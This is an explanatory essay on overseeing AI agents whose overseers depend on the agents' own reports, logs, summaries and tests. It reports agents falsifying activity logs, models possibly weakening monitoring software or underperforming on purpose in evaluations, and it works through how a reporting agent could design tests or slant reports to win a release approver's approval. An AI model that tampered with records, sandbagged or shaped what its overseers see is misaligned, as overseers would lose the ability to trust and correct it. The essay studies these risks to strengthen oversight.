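# Overseeing AI systems that control the information their overseers rely on

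## What overseers see, and who supplies it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. The overseer is the person or institution that judges the system's conduct and can correct, stop or retrain it. To do this, the overseer has to find out what the system did.

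Overseers often learn what an AI system did from the system itself, or from other AI systems built like it. This is most problematic with AI agents. An agent takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company database, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Afterwards, somebody reads what the agent left behind and decides whether the work was sound.

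### The release report

Suppose a company ships a new version of its software every week, and an AI agent prepares each release. The agent gathers the changes that programmers and other agents have made, assembles them into a working program, and runs automated tests to check that the product still behaves as it should. It then writes a one-page report, marked green at the top if the release is ready to go out and red if it is not. One person, the approver, reads the report and approves or rejects the release. She does not read the code or rerun the tests, so almost everything she knows about the release comes from the agent's report.

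Research on people in similar positions suggests that she will not often look further. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed and interviewed software practitioners about the permissions they grant to AI agents. A permission request could make people stop and think, but familiarity or time pressure made them more likely to approve and move on. Six interviewees did not consider agents transparent, four did, and three gave a qualified yes. Of the survey respondents, 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. The parallel is loose because these practitioners were deciding on permissions rather than whole releases, but a weekly green mark would also soon become familiar.

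### What oversight needs

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, sets out four components of effective oversight. Overseers need to know what the agent can do, what its limits are and how it tends to fail. They need to observe its actions, including the intermediate steps and assumptions behind a result. They need control, such as the power to restrict the agent's tools and data or to forbid a course of action. And they need to intervene in time, by pausing the agent, redirecting it or undoing its work before errors compound.

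Intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. A pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has been doing or that anything is wrong. The builders of the agents that Passi and Singh observed nevertheless emphasized intervention, and at times control, while playing down knowledge and observation. They did so partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent did.

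Knowledge and observation depend on information, whereas control and intervention depend largely on power. Gaube and colleagues make much the same distinction. In their framework, monitoring meets the epistemic requirements of oversight (what the overseer must be aware of), and intervention meets the causal ones (the authority, skill and means to change what happens). They add that monitoring can fail because the relevant sign never reaches the overseer, the overseer misses it, or the overseer misreads it. Better information channels fix only the first of these failures.

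Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. One task was to label when a fruit fly's leg is on the ground and when it is in the air. To check the labels, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right leg tips over a couple of seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should move in opposition, and if they do not, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check required both the plot and knowledge of how flies walk, but it could still miss an error. An agent that passes data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one, can shift every label by one video frame and leave the plot looking plausible.

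By this measure, the release approver has complete control over the release and can intervene at the right time, before customers get the software. But her knowledge and observation both depend on the page. If the agent marks a broken release green, she can still block it but will see no reason to.

### Seven channels

A channel is a path by which information about the system or its effects reaches the overseer. The record is everything about the system's work that the overseer can inspect. Seven channels supply most of the record of an agent's work. The agent writes the content of some channels and may be able to edit the content of others, while a few only log what the agent does.

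| Channel | In the release example | Who writes it | The agent's hold on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The assembled program | The agent, wholly or in part | Full, until it hands the work over |
| Self-report | The agent's statement that it ran every test | The agent | Full: it picks every word |
| Log | A timed list of messages, commands and results | Recording software, which copies in the agent's own words | It can edit the log if the file lies within its reach; otherwise the log merely records it |
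| Test results | Pass or fail for each test | The test program | Partial, if it writes or selects the tests or can reach the results |
| Summary | The one-page report | The agent, or another model | Full if it writes the summary, partial if another model summarises its words |
| Reasoning trace | The steps the agent writes out before it acts | The agent | Full while writing; afterwards the same as for the log |
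| Review by another model | A second model's comments on the changes | The other model | Indirect: it supplies much of what the reviewer reads |

An overseer with enough skill and time can examine the output directly, because it is the work itself rather than an account of it. But a correct output can come from an unsound method. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its figures fell within the team's tolerance, so the researchers would have accepted the work if they had looked only at the output. When they went through the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

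They caught the error because they could reconstruct the steps, which is what logs are for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's activity log as a record of all its inputs and outputs, including the model's reasoning traces and planned actions. The agent does not normally write this log itself. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, explains that recording software generates the log and sets its structure: the type of each step, the identifier of the model, and how the steps are nested. The content comes from the run and includes the model's own messages. If the agent writes that all tests are complete, the log entry is therefore good evidence that it wrote those words but weak evidence that the tests finished.

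A recorder's location affects what it can capture and whether the agent can tamper with it. Some recorders run inside the agent's own software, where they can pick up detail about its internal workings. Others intercept the agent's calls to tools and outside services. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog and propose their own logging format, warn about controls inside the harness, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. The agent can influence components there, so a strong design keeps the logs out of its reach. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes this a rule that the system that watched the agent must write the record, and the agent never may. The paper cites agents that falsified their own activity logs during an evaluation in July 2026.

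Companies can also sign a log cryptographically, so that any later edit can be detected. Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature shows that a known signer produced the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is complete or true. Their format includes a prose summary of the work, and the signature covers it along with the timestamps, whether or not the summary is accurate. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes the related point that an unaltered log used as legal evidence can still fail to show which legally relevant fact it establishes.

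Even a complete and unaltered log is useful only if someone reads it. Passi and Singh describe a run in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log came to 7,230 words. An overseer with many tasks to judge will want a summary instead, and a model can write one in seconds. The overseer may then read a summary written by the agent itself, even though the agent could not alter the log.

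Test results seem safer because a test program's output doesn't depend on the agent's judgment of its own work, but a pass means only that the tests that ran found nothing wrong. The agent may have written some of those tests or chosen which ones to run, and in the release example it also copies the results onto the page. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who describes work as "verified" also state who or what checked it, what the evidence was, how separate the checker was from the agent, and what rule determined when checking stopped. The release report shows a green mark without any of this information.

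A model writes its own reasoning traces, though they can look like part of the recording because they usually reach the overseer inside a log. Passi and Singh regard such explanations as unstable evidence. A review by another model has the advantage of a different author, but the size of that advantage depends partly on how much the two models differ. At some companies, the same family of models now writes both the work and the review.

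### How much of the material AI already produces

Code is the AI output that companies count most often. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote on 22 April that AI now generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers then approved it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.

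Both companies are reporting on themselves, both sell the AI in question, and they measure different things. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude, and it acknowledges gaps in the attribution. A higher estimate from its leadership, 90% or more, includes scripts and experimental code. Fortune (2026) reported in January on an outside study of programmers more widely, published in *Science*, which produced a much lower estimate: AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-hosting site GitHub. The company figures are best read as a sign of how much code AI writes where it is used most.

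AI does some of the checking as well. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge, and a Claude judge decides whether Claude's coding sessions count as successes. Anthropic estimates from a retrospective analysis that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. But Anthropic credits the code in that analysis to its engineers, so the estimate doesn't show how well Claude catches mistakes in code that Claude wrote. Human review has become a bottleneck at the company, which gives reviewers a reason to rely on whatever shorter account is available. The ordinary history of a codebase is not much help to them because, as Kainan and Hershman note, it shows what changed but not which model made the change or which tools it called.

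### Asymmetry, dependence and control

Three conditions can weaken an overseer's position, and people often treat them as one. The system may know more than the overseer, the overseer may have to rely on the system, or the system may be able to shape what the overseer sees. Each can occur largely or entirely without the other two.

Information asymmetry means that the system has information relevant to judging its conduct that the overseer lacks. For example, a taxi driver knows the city's traffic far better than a visitor in the back seat. But the visitor can check the route, distance and time on her own phone. She depends on the phone for these facts, but she does not have to take the driver's word for them, and the driver cannot alter the map.

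Epistemic dependence means that the overseer's belief rests on someone else's word or work, which she cannot fully check. Patients depend on their doctors in this way, but doctors also know more than their patients and choose what to tell them. Nearly all human sources can withhold information or choose what to show, so a bathroom scale is close to a case of dependence alone. Its owner cannot inspect the mechanism each morning and takes the reading on trust. The reading may be wrong, but the scale holds no further information about her weight and cannot choose which number to display.

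Information control means that the system can influence what the overseer sees. For example, a delivery driver parks his van in front of a shop's security camera and goes to lunch. He does not know what happens behind the van, and the shopkeeper does not rely on him to tell her, since she can walk outside and look. Yet for an hour he controls what her camera shows, without meaning to. Control depends on what the system can affect, and it can do harm even when the system does not intend to deceive.

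Dependence and control tend to occur together when an overseer relies on a written report, because whoever writes the report decides what it includes. The release agent also knows more than the approver, so she faces all three conditions, and a change that eases one may leave the others unchanged. If the test server sent its results straight to her, the agent would no longer control that channel, but it would still know far more about the release than she does. If she had a free day and the skill to rerun the tests herself, she would depend on the agent less, but it would still write the report. If the agent attached twenty pages of detail, she would have more of its information, but she could not check those pages either, and the agent would have chosen what went into them.

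## Epistemic dependence: relying on a source one cannot check

The release approver believes that the software works because an agent reported that it does, and she cannot fully check the report. Most of what people believe depends on similar trust. They accept a doctor's diagnosis or a physicist's result without seeing the evidence, and many could not follow the evidence if they saw it. Philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to trust human experts in this way, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI systems.

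### Why deferring to an expert can be rational

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) defends relying on experts for questions that evidence can settle. Hardwig starts from the premise that people believe far more than they could gather the evidence for, and that some of this evidence is beyond their ability to understand. He believed, for example, that relativity physics was correct, although he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books and articles that supported his belief.

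Hardwig then considers an expert, A, who has evidence for some proposition p, and a layperson, B, who has none. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, for example because B knows that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that B can then rationally believe p, even if B cannot carry out that inquiry, assess its results or even understand them. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and individuals would become less rational as their society learned more, which he finds paradoxical.

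Hardwig concludes that B should defer to A. Sustained inquiry makes A less likely to be wrong than B, so B would usually do worse by relying on her own judgment.

Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are not evidence for p at all is open to dispute. He argues that the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence, but many people would count a reliable expert's opinion as evidence. Hardwig foresaw this objection and replied that most of his argument needs only the weaker premise that B's reasons depend on A's. That dependence is enough to cause trouble for an overseer. If the release agent never ran the tests, the approver may still have been reasonable to trust it, but nothing connects her belief to the state of the software.

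B also loses some intellectual independence by deferring. She can raise an objection, but only people with A's expertise can judge it, and she may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems right to her. She can ask other experts about A, but she then relies on them as well. Hardwig says B can still reasonably refuse to defer if A has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He adds that such faults matter less among A's peers, who will detect them because they can test the arguments themselves.

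Hardwig's defense therefore applies to the approver only if she has good reasons to believe the agent did the checking. If those reasons come from the agent's own report, she needs a further reason to trust the report.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that Hardwig makes a layperson's trust look blind. Someone who lacks an expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's are good. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two rival experts. She could instead try to settle the disputed issue herself, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes this as extremely unpromising, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage. An overseer often has only one system to judge, but she can look for the same five kinds of evidence.

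**Arguments.** An AI system writes the arguments for its conclusions, so it has full control over them and can supply any number. Goldman argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's premises can still learn from watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. He warns that speed and polish are weak signs of expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have them too. They are weaker still in a language model, which can write fluently whether or not it is right. The approver also has no debate to watch, since the report comes from one side.

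**Agreement among experts.** A second opinion helps only if it is at least partly independent of the first. Goldman shows this with conditional probabilities. Let H be the claim that a release is sound, and let X and Y stand for the first and second reviewer endorsing it. The weight of the two endorsements together is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

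Suppose the first reviewer endorses 90% of sound releases and 30% of faulty ones. Its endorsement then multiplies the odds that a release is sound by three. If a second reviewer has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes, its endorsement raises the total multiplier to nine. But if the second reviewer endorses 80% of the releases the first endorses, whether they are sound or faulty, its endorsement multiplies the odds by one and the total stays at three. Adding a hundred more reviewers of that kind would not change the total. A second model that reads only the agent's account of its work can come close to this case, and similar models may also make the same mistakes for other reasons.

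**Appraisal by third parties.** Goldman includes formal credentials in this category because they record other experts' judgment that someone is competent. Evaluations by developers and outside organizations play a similar role for AI. Evaluators can keep the system from writing its own assessment, but their assessment may not apply to the system now in use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, which Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The reviewers point out that evaluation results for one version do not carry over to later versions unless the company controls and retests its changes. They add that a model deployed inside the company might be able to access the evaluation software, which would give it some influence over its own credentials.

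**Interests and biases.** A novice can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An AI agent's training may have rewarded it for work that looks finished, which could bias its reports in much the same way. An overseer would have to learn about the training from the developer, whom the agent does not control but who has a commercial interest. Goldman considers a bias that runs through a whole field harder for novices to detect than one expert's financial interest, and a bias from a common training method would be of this kind.

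Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess today may become easy for anyone to assess later. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can work that out in advance, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a car owner who could not have named the right repair can tell that the car now runs.

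AI agents are well suited to this test because they complete many tasks, and some of their failures are obvious. If a release crashes on customers' phones, the approver will hear about it without asking the agent. But a security flaw may stay hidden for years, so a clean record is weak evidence that the agent avoids such flaws. The value of the record also depends on who decided which past jobs counted as successes.

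### Checking a gauge by its own readings

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave an example of a worthless track record in 2000. A driver named Roxanne does not know whether her fuel gauge works. One day it reads full, so she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the reading was correct. The next day it reads a quarter full, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten and decides that the gauge is reliable, although a broken gauge would have produced the same record.

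Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, illustrates it with colored cards. Someone who has no idea whether her color vision is reliable looks at a card. It looks red, so she believes that it is red. Because it both looks red and is red, she infers that her vision worked. She does this with many cards, finds no errors, and generalizes that her color vision is reliable. If she may take the first card's color at face value, every later step seems to be simple logic or ordinary generalization. Cohen had earlier called knowledge gained with so little effort "easy knowledge."

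His objection is that she could have predicted the result before she began. She compares each apparent color only with itself, so she knows every comparison will count in her favor. In terms of Goldman's formula, a perfect score is as likely if her vision is bad as if it is good, so the score should not change her mind.

Vogel and Cohen disagree about where the reasoning fails. Vogel proposes that nobody may use a rule of inference to establish that the same rule is reliable. On his view, the count of correct results can stand, and only the step from the count to reliability is wrong. Cohen replies that the count is already tainted, because the person used her color vision to make each entry. His reply matters for oversight. If a system reports that it has made no errors so far, and only the system decided what counted as an error, the overseer has no more reason to accept the report than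 to accept a claim that the system is reliable, even though the report can sound like a modest fact from which she may draw her own conclusions.

Cohen grants that such a test can yield a little evidence. The cards might have seemed to change color as she watched, which would have been a sign of trouble. Likewise, contradictions in a system's own records are worth looking for, but a consistently repeated error will not produce any.

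Suppose the release agent has sent 52 weekly reports and now adds a line stating that all 52 of its verdicts were correct. If it based that figure on its own test results, the line adds almost nothing. Cohen discusses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg in which a reader already knows that a newspaper is reliable. Reading and believing one sentence does not entitle her to be even slightly more confident about the next. Similarly, the approver may have had excellent grounds for trusting the first report, but 51 more green marks that nobody has checked should not increase her trust. Customers' crash reports would be a better basis for the count because the agent does not write them.

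### When AI builds the tools of oversight

A company that uses AI throughout its engineering can end up in Roxanne's position on a larger scale. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the dependence becomes circular when AI helps build the tools that people will later use to oversee AI, such as monitoring software, evaluations and logs. Oversight is then another thing a system could attack rather than a separate protection against it.

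Engineers could gradually come to depend on AI systems to check other AI systems. For example, a model helps write a monitor and introduces a mistake that makes the monitor miss a certain kind of fault. The engineers test the monitor with cases that a similar model wrote, and these leave out the same kind of fault. The monitor then reports few problems, which the engineers take as a sign that their AI systems are working well, so they have the next model write more of the monitoring code.

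The reviewers describe two ways in which a model in use today could weaken a company's safety infrastructure and leave gaps for a later model to exploit. A misaligned model might do so on purpose, or the organization might drift into it by relying on AI too much, without anyone intending harm. The reviewers do not claim that either has happened at Google DeepMind. They raise these possibilities to show that the company had not justified its reliance on human oversight.

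It is hard to tell from public figures how much monitoring software AI systems have written. Anthropic's figure for Claude's share of its code, for example, covers the whole codebase and does not give a separate share for monitoring software. Even if an AI wrote the monitor, engineers can test it by planting faults in a release and counting how many it flags, much as someone can test a fuel gauge by pouring a measured amount of fuel into an empty tank. This works provided that the engineers choose realistic faults and can still recognize one that the monitor missed.

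### Losing the skill to check

Overseers may become less able to check an AI system's work over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, describes how dependence can deepen as a system improves. People stay competent through practice, and the AI system now does the work they used to practice on. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that an AI drafted, rather than drafting her own, may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

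The article does not measure loss of skill. It mentions flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, although they had the information to catch the mistake. That result concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust a system that is usually right, which can affect pilots whose skills are intact. The article also notes that Anthropic, which has found AI use concentrated in mid-to-high-wage knowledge work, explicitly declines to predict widespread deskilling. The mechanism is plausible, but the article does not establish how fast it works or how common it is.

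Where it does operate, it changes the overseer's position in Hardwig's scheme. An experienced programmer who reads an agent's code is the agent's peer for that purpose, and she can detect a bad argument by testing it. If she loses the skill, she becomes a layperson who must decide whether to trust the source. The researcher who checked fly-leg labels with a plot could do so because she knew how flies walk. A successor who had only read the agent's summaries might not think of the plot. The article recommends regular practice without the system, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot.

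### How other institutions cope

All of this may be too strong, since it would also count against modern science and medicine, which depend on trust throughout and still work. Hardwig's own example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 sightings of short-lived particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number, and none could have done the experiment alone. Hardwig thinks we should still call the result knowledge, even if it belongs to the group rather than to any one member.

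The reply is right that dependence alone does not make a belief unreasonable. But the physicists had protections that an overseer of AI may lack. Each specialist had colleagues who could follow that part of the work, and Hardwig notes that scientists repeat an experiment when it is important and looks suspicious. One of the physicists expected another group to produce a better measurement with a different technique within three years. Rival groups with separate equipment come close to meeting Goldman's condition for useful agreement, because a mistake in one laboratory need not recur in the other. Human experts also risk losing their reputations and careers if somebody exposes them.

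When an overseer relies on several copies of one model, their reports are far from independent. The external reviewers warn that instances with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior) can all fail in the same way, and that AI may produce more output than people can realistically review. Specialists who could act as peers are scarce outside the companies. According to the World Economic Forum article, the EU's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the organizations it regulates. The reviewers add that other safety-critical industries never rely on product tests alone, but also require evidence about how the organization works and whether its safety staff are competent.

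Overseers of AI have one advantage over patients and most employers. They can give a system the same job a thousand times, with known answers, and count its mistakes, which no hospital could do with a surgeon. The count is informative only if the system performs the same way in the test as it does at work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* criticizes Google DeepMind for giving no argument to rule out deliberate underperformance in its evaluations, even though the company acknowledged that a model might do this.

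## Strategic reporting: what an informed party will reveal

A good track record can show that a source is competent, but a competent source may still have reasons to slant its reports. Economists study this problem by assuming that an informed party says whatever serves its interests, and working out how much a careful listener can still learn. The answer depends on whether the listener can check what she hears and whether the informed party must decide in advance what it will report.

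### The principal-agent problem

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) uses the example of a repairman who looks after a machine. The owner (the principal) cannot see how hard the repairman (the agent) works. She sees only how long the machine runs before it breaks down, which depends partly on luck. If she pays a flat wage, he gains nothing by working hard. If she pays by running time, he works harder but loses pay for breakdowns he could not have prevented. Both end up worse off than if she could watch him work.

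Holmstrom then asks when extra information would help. Suppose the owner can find out which component failed, and the repairman had no control over one of them. This tells her something about his effort that the running time does not, so she can pay him more when that component was to blame. In general, an extra signal is valuable if and only if it is informative about the agent's action, beyond what the outcome already shows. With x for the outcome, y for the signal and a for the action, the signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability splits into two parts:

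f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a).

For any given outcome, in other words, the action has no influence on the signal. Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect. When it does cost something, the principal can save money by checking at random or only after a bad outcome. If the check is precise and the penalty high enough, a very small chance of being checked will keep the agent working.

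The same condition applies to the release report. If the AI agent would write the same green mark whatever it had done, the mark carries no information about its conduct. In Holmstrom's model, both parties observe a signal that neither of them writes. A person who can influence the signal may improve it without doing better work. Holmstrom (1991) cites a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to statewide tests to raise her own performance rating.

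### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. A green mark that the approver takes on the agent's word is an example. If the agent wants approval for every release, good or bad, it would put any mark or wording that made approval more likely on every report, and the approver would learn nothing from it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of teaching slides from MIT, includes this among the cases in which cheap talk conveys nothing.

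Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that an informed party can convey some information when its interests partly agree with the listener's. Suppose the quality of a release, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The approver chooses a, the share of customers who receive the release at first, and wants it to match θ, so her loss is (a − θ)². The agent wants a slightly wider release, so its loss is (a − θ − b)², where b is its bias. If θ is 0.5 and b is 0.1, the approver prefers to start with 50% of customers and the agent prefers 60%.

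The agent cannot credibly report the exact quality. If she believed its numbers, it would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. If she expected this and subtracted 0.1, it would report 0.7, and so on. A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the agent says only whether the quality is below or above some cutoff c. On hearing "below," she assumes the average of that range, c/2, and on hearing "above," she assumes (1 + c)/2. The agent will report honestly only if, at the cutoff itself, it has no preference between the two messages. Its preferred share there is c + b, which must therefore lie halfway between her two responses:

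c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. She sends the release to 15% of customers if she hears "below" and to 65% if she hears "above." At a quality of exactly 0.3, the agent wants 40%, which is 25 percentage points from either option. It prefers 15% for any worse release and 65% for any better one, so it has no reason to lie.

With a bias b of 0.1, the agent cannot credibly divide the quality scale into more than two ranges. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) shows that neighboring ranges must differ in width by 4b, and in this example the ranges get wider as quality rises. Even if the first of three ranges had no width, the other two would need widths of 0.4 and 0.8, which do not fit between 0 and 1. Three ranges are possible only if b is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. Once b reaches 1/4, the cutoff falls to zero and no informative report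 is credible.

The two-part report is still useful because it reduces the approver's average squared error from about 0.083 to about 0.031. Without it, she would send every release to 50% of customers. She learns more from bad news than from good news, since "below" narrows the quality to a range of 0.3 and "above" leaves a range of 0.7. The agent's average loss is hers plus b², so it would also gain from exact reporting if she could believe its numbers. Even the vague report is not guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium (a pattern of behavior that neither party would gain by abandoning on its own) in which the agent's messages mean nothing and the approver ignores them.

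An overseer can sometimes do better by fixing her decision rule in advance. Wolitzky notes that this commitment makes more outcomes possible than cheap talk does. For example, the approver could let the agent choose the share of customers, up to 90%. The agent would usually choose a share 10 percentage points too high, but the approver's average squared error would fall to about 0.009. This works only because the bias is small. An agent that always wanted the widest possible release would choose 90% every time.

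The approver could also ask for a comparison. Wolitzky describes a seller who knows what each of two goods is worth to a buyer and wants to sell one, no matter which. The seller can raise the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 by honestly saying which is better. Similarly, an agent that wants some release approved, but does not care which, could tell the approver which of two candidates is sounder. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, because even a slight preference between the two could determine the answer.

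Adding noise to a channel can also improve communication. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) recount Roger Myerson's example of a sender whose carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in just one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation holds. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this uncertainty can make the sender willing to use it where a reliable message would have failed. They find that a small amount of random error can improve communication for almost every level of bias in the quadratic case above.

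### Verifiable disclosure

Now suppose that the agent can leave things out but cannot lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed this situation in 1981. For example, the company's server runs 100 tests on every release and signs the score. The agent can attach the signed score to its report or leave it off, but cannot change it. Every score from 0 to 100 is equally common, and the agent always wants the approver to think that the score is as high as possible. Under cheap talk, such an agent would reveal nothing. Here it reveals everything, for the following reasons:

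1. If the agent never attached the score, the approver would assume the average, 50.
2. The agent would then gain by attaching any score above 50. A missing score would therefore mean 50 or less, and she would assume 25.
3. Now any score above 25 is worth attaching, so she would assume 12.5 when the score is missing.
4. The same reasoning lowers her assumption to 6, then 3, 1.5, 0.5 and finally 0.

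The agent ends up attaching every score except perhaps 0, and the approver treats a missing score as 0. Economists call this unraveling. It only requires the approver to draw the right conclusion from a missing score, not to demand the score or punish the agent for omitting it.

That conclusion holds only if the approver knows that a score exists. Suppose the server fails half the time, leaving no score, and the approver cannot tell when this has happened. A missing score now often means only that the server failed, and the releases affected by these failures have an average quality of 50. The agent can therefore hide every score below about 41, and the approver will treat a missing score as about 41. A company can prevent this by having the server notify the approver directly whether the tests ran, or by setting a list of results that every report must include.

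She also has to know which way the agent is biased, or she cannot tell whether a missing score is likely to be high or low. She has to take that likelihood into account, because an approver who always assumes 50 when there is no score lets the agent hide everything below 50. Disclosure must also take few resources, or the agent will leave out low scores when disclosing them would gain it too little. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that when disclosure takes resources, additional informants can even leave the receiver worse off. Evidence that the receiver lacks the resources to check is little better than cheap talk.

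Many real reports fall between these two cases. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats free lying and the inability to lie as the ends of a continuum, with lies that cost the sender something in between. If customers' crash reports sometimes expose a false green mark and the company then retrains the agent, the agent's reports may belong in the middle. But that depends on whether retraining works as a cost to the agent, which is less clear than whether being fired is a cost to an employee.

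### Bayesian persuasion

An agent that reports every result truthfully can still control what the overseer learns if it chooses the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction. The prosecutor decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires a full and honest report of what they show. Designing the investigation helps the prosecutor even though the judge knows exactly how it works and that it was designed to get convictions.

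Their numbers carry over to the release example. Suppose 30% of releases are safe. The approver minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she approves a release if she is at least 50% confident that it is safe. (At exactly 50% she has no preference, and we assume she approves.) Without a test, she would block every release. The agent wants approval and designs the test before anyone knows whether a particular release is safe.

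Of every 100 releases, its best design passes all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The approver knows that half of the releases that pass are safe, so she approves all 60. She blocks the 40 that fail because she knows they are all unsafe.

| Test, for 100 releases | Approved | Unsafe releases approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |
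| Test designed by the agent | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The approver makes 70 correct decisions with or without the agent's test. With the test, she approves the 30 safe releases, but she also approves 30 unsafe ones that she would otherwise have blocked. Only the agent benefits, because its approval rate rises from zero to 60%, and it does this without lying or hiding any results.

The rules of probability require the approver's confidence, averaged over all the results she might see, to equal her starting confidence. Here that is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. To get as many approvals as possible within this limit, the agent gives her just enough confidence to approve when a release passes, and none when it fails. If it let one more unsafe release pass, her confidence in a passing release would drop below 50% and she would block everything again.

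At many companies, most releases are probably safe. If 80% were safe, the approver would approve by default. The agent would then do best with a test that revealed nothing, because the approver would approve every release, including the unsafe 20%. An agent that wants approval gains from an informative test only if the overseer would otherwise refuse.

The approver may also gain less than she expects from having the test server send its results straight to her. Kamenica and Gentzkow already assume that the sender cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known, and they prove that the sender gains at least as much under this assumption as in any other communication game with the same preferences and starting beliefs. So if the agent still chooses the tests, a secure path for the results is not enough to make them useful to her.

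She can do better by committing to a stricter standard for approval than she would otherwise use. Suppose she announces that she will approve only releases that are at least 90% likely to be safe, and keeps to this even when a release is 60% likely to be safe and approving it looks sensible. The agent's best test can then let through only about 3 unsafe releases alongside the 30 safe ones, so about 97 of her 100 decisions will be correct.

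The agent also needs to know the approver's standard precisely. At exactly 50% confidence she only just approves, so if her real standard were 55%, the agent's test would win no approvals. Robertson makes a similar point about the prosecutor, who needs to know precisely how much the judge dislikes a wrongful conviction. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know how likely defendants are to be guilty. An agent unsure of the approver's standard might aim for 60% confidence to be safe. Its test would then pass only 20 unsafe releases, and she would make 80 correct decisions instead of 70. An overseer may therefore gain by keeping her exact standard private, although she would then lose the benefit of announcing a strict one.

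All these figures assume that the approver understands the test. In Bayesian persuasion, as Kamenica (2019) defines it, decision makers know how the information is generated and respond to it rationally. A busy approver may instead assume that any release that passes has passed a thorough test. The agent could then win approval every time with a test that passes everything, and the 60% limit would not apply.

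### How far the models apply to AI agents

The sender in these models skillfully pursues a goal. A trained AI system may not maximize anything, may have no interest in approval, and has no wage to lose. Holmström's results on pay concern a worker who cares about money and dislikes risk, so they transfer poorly to AI systems. The nonfinancial tools that Holmström came to emphasize in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016) are more useful here. For instance, a company can decide which tasks to combine in one job, so it can prevent the agent that prepares a release from also choosing the tests.

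Training can select for reports that win approval, so a system can behave as if it wanted approval even if it wants nothing. If people reward reports that persuade them, persuasive phrases will become more common whether or not the work behind them is good. Those phrases will then be weaker evidence of good work, much as the theory of cheap talk predicts.
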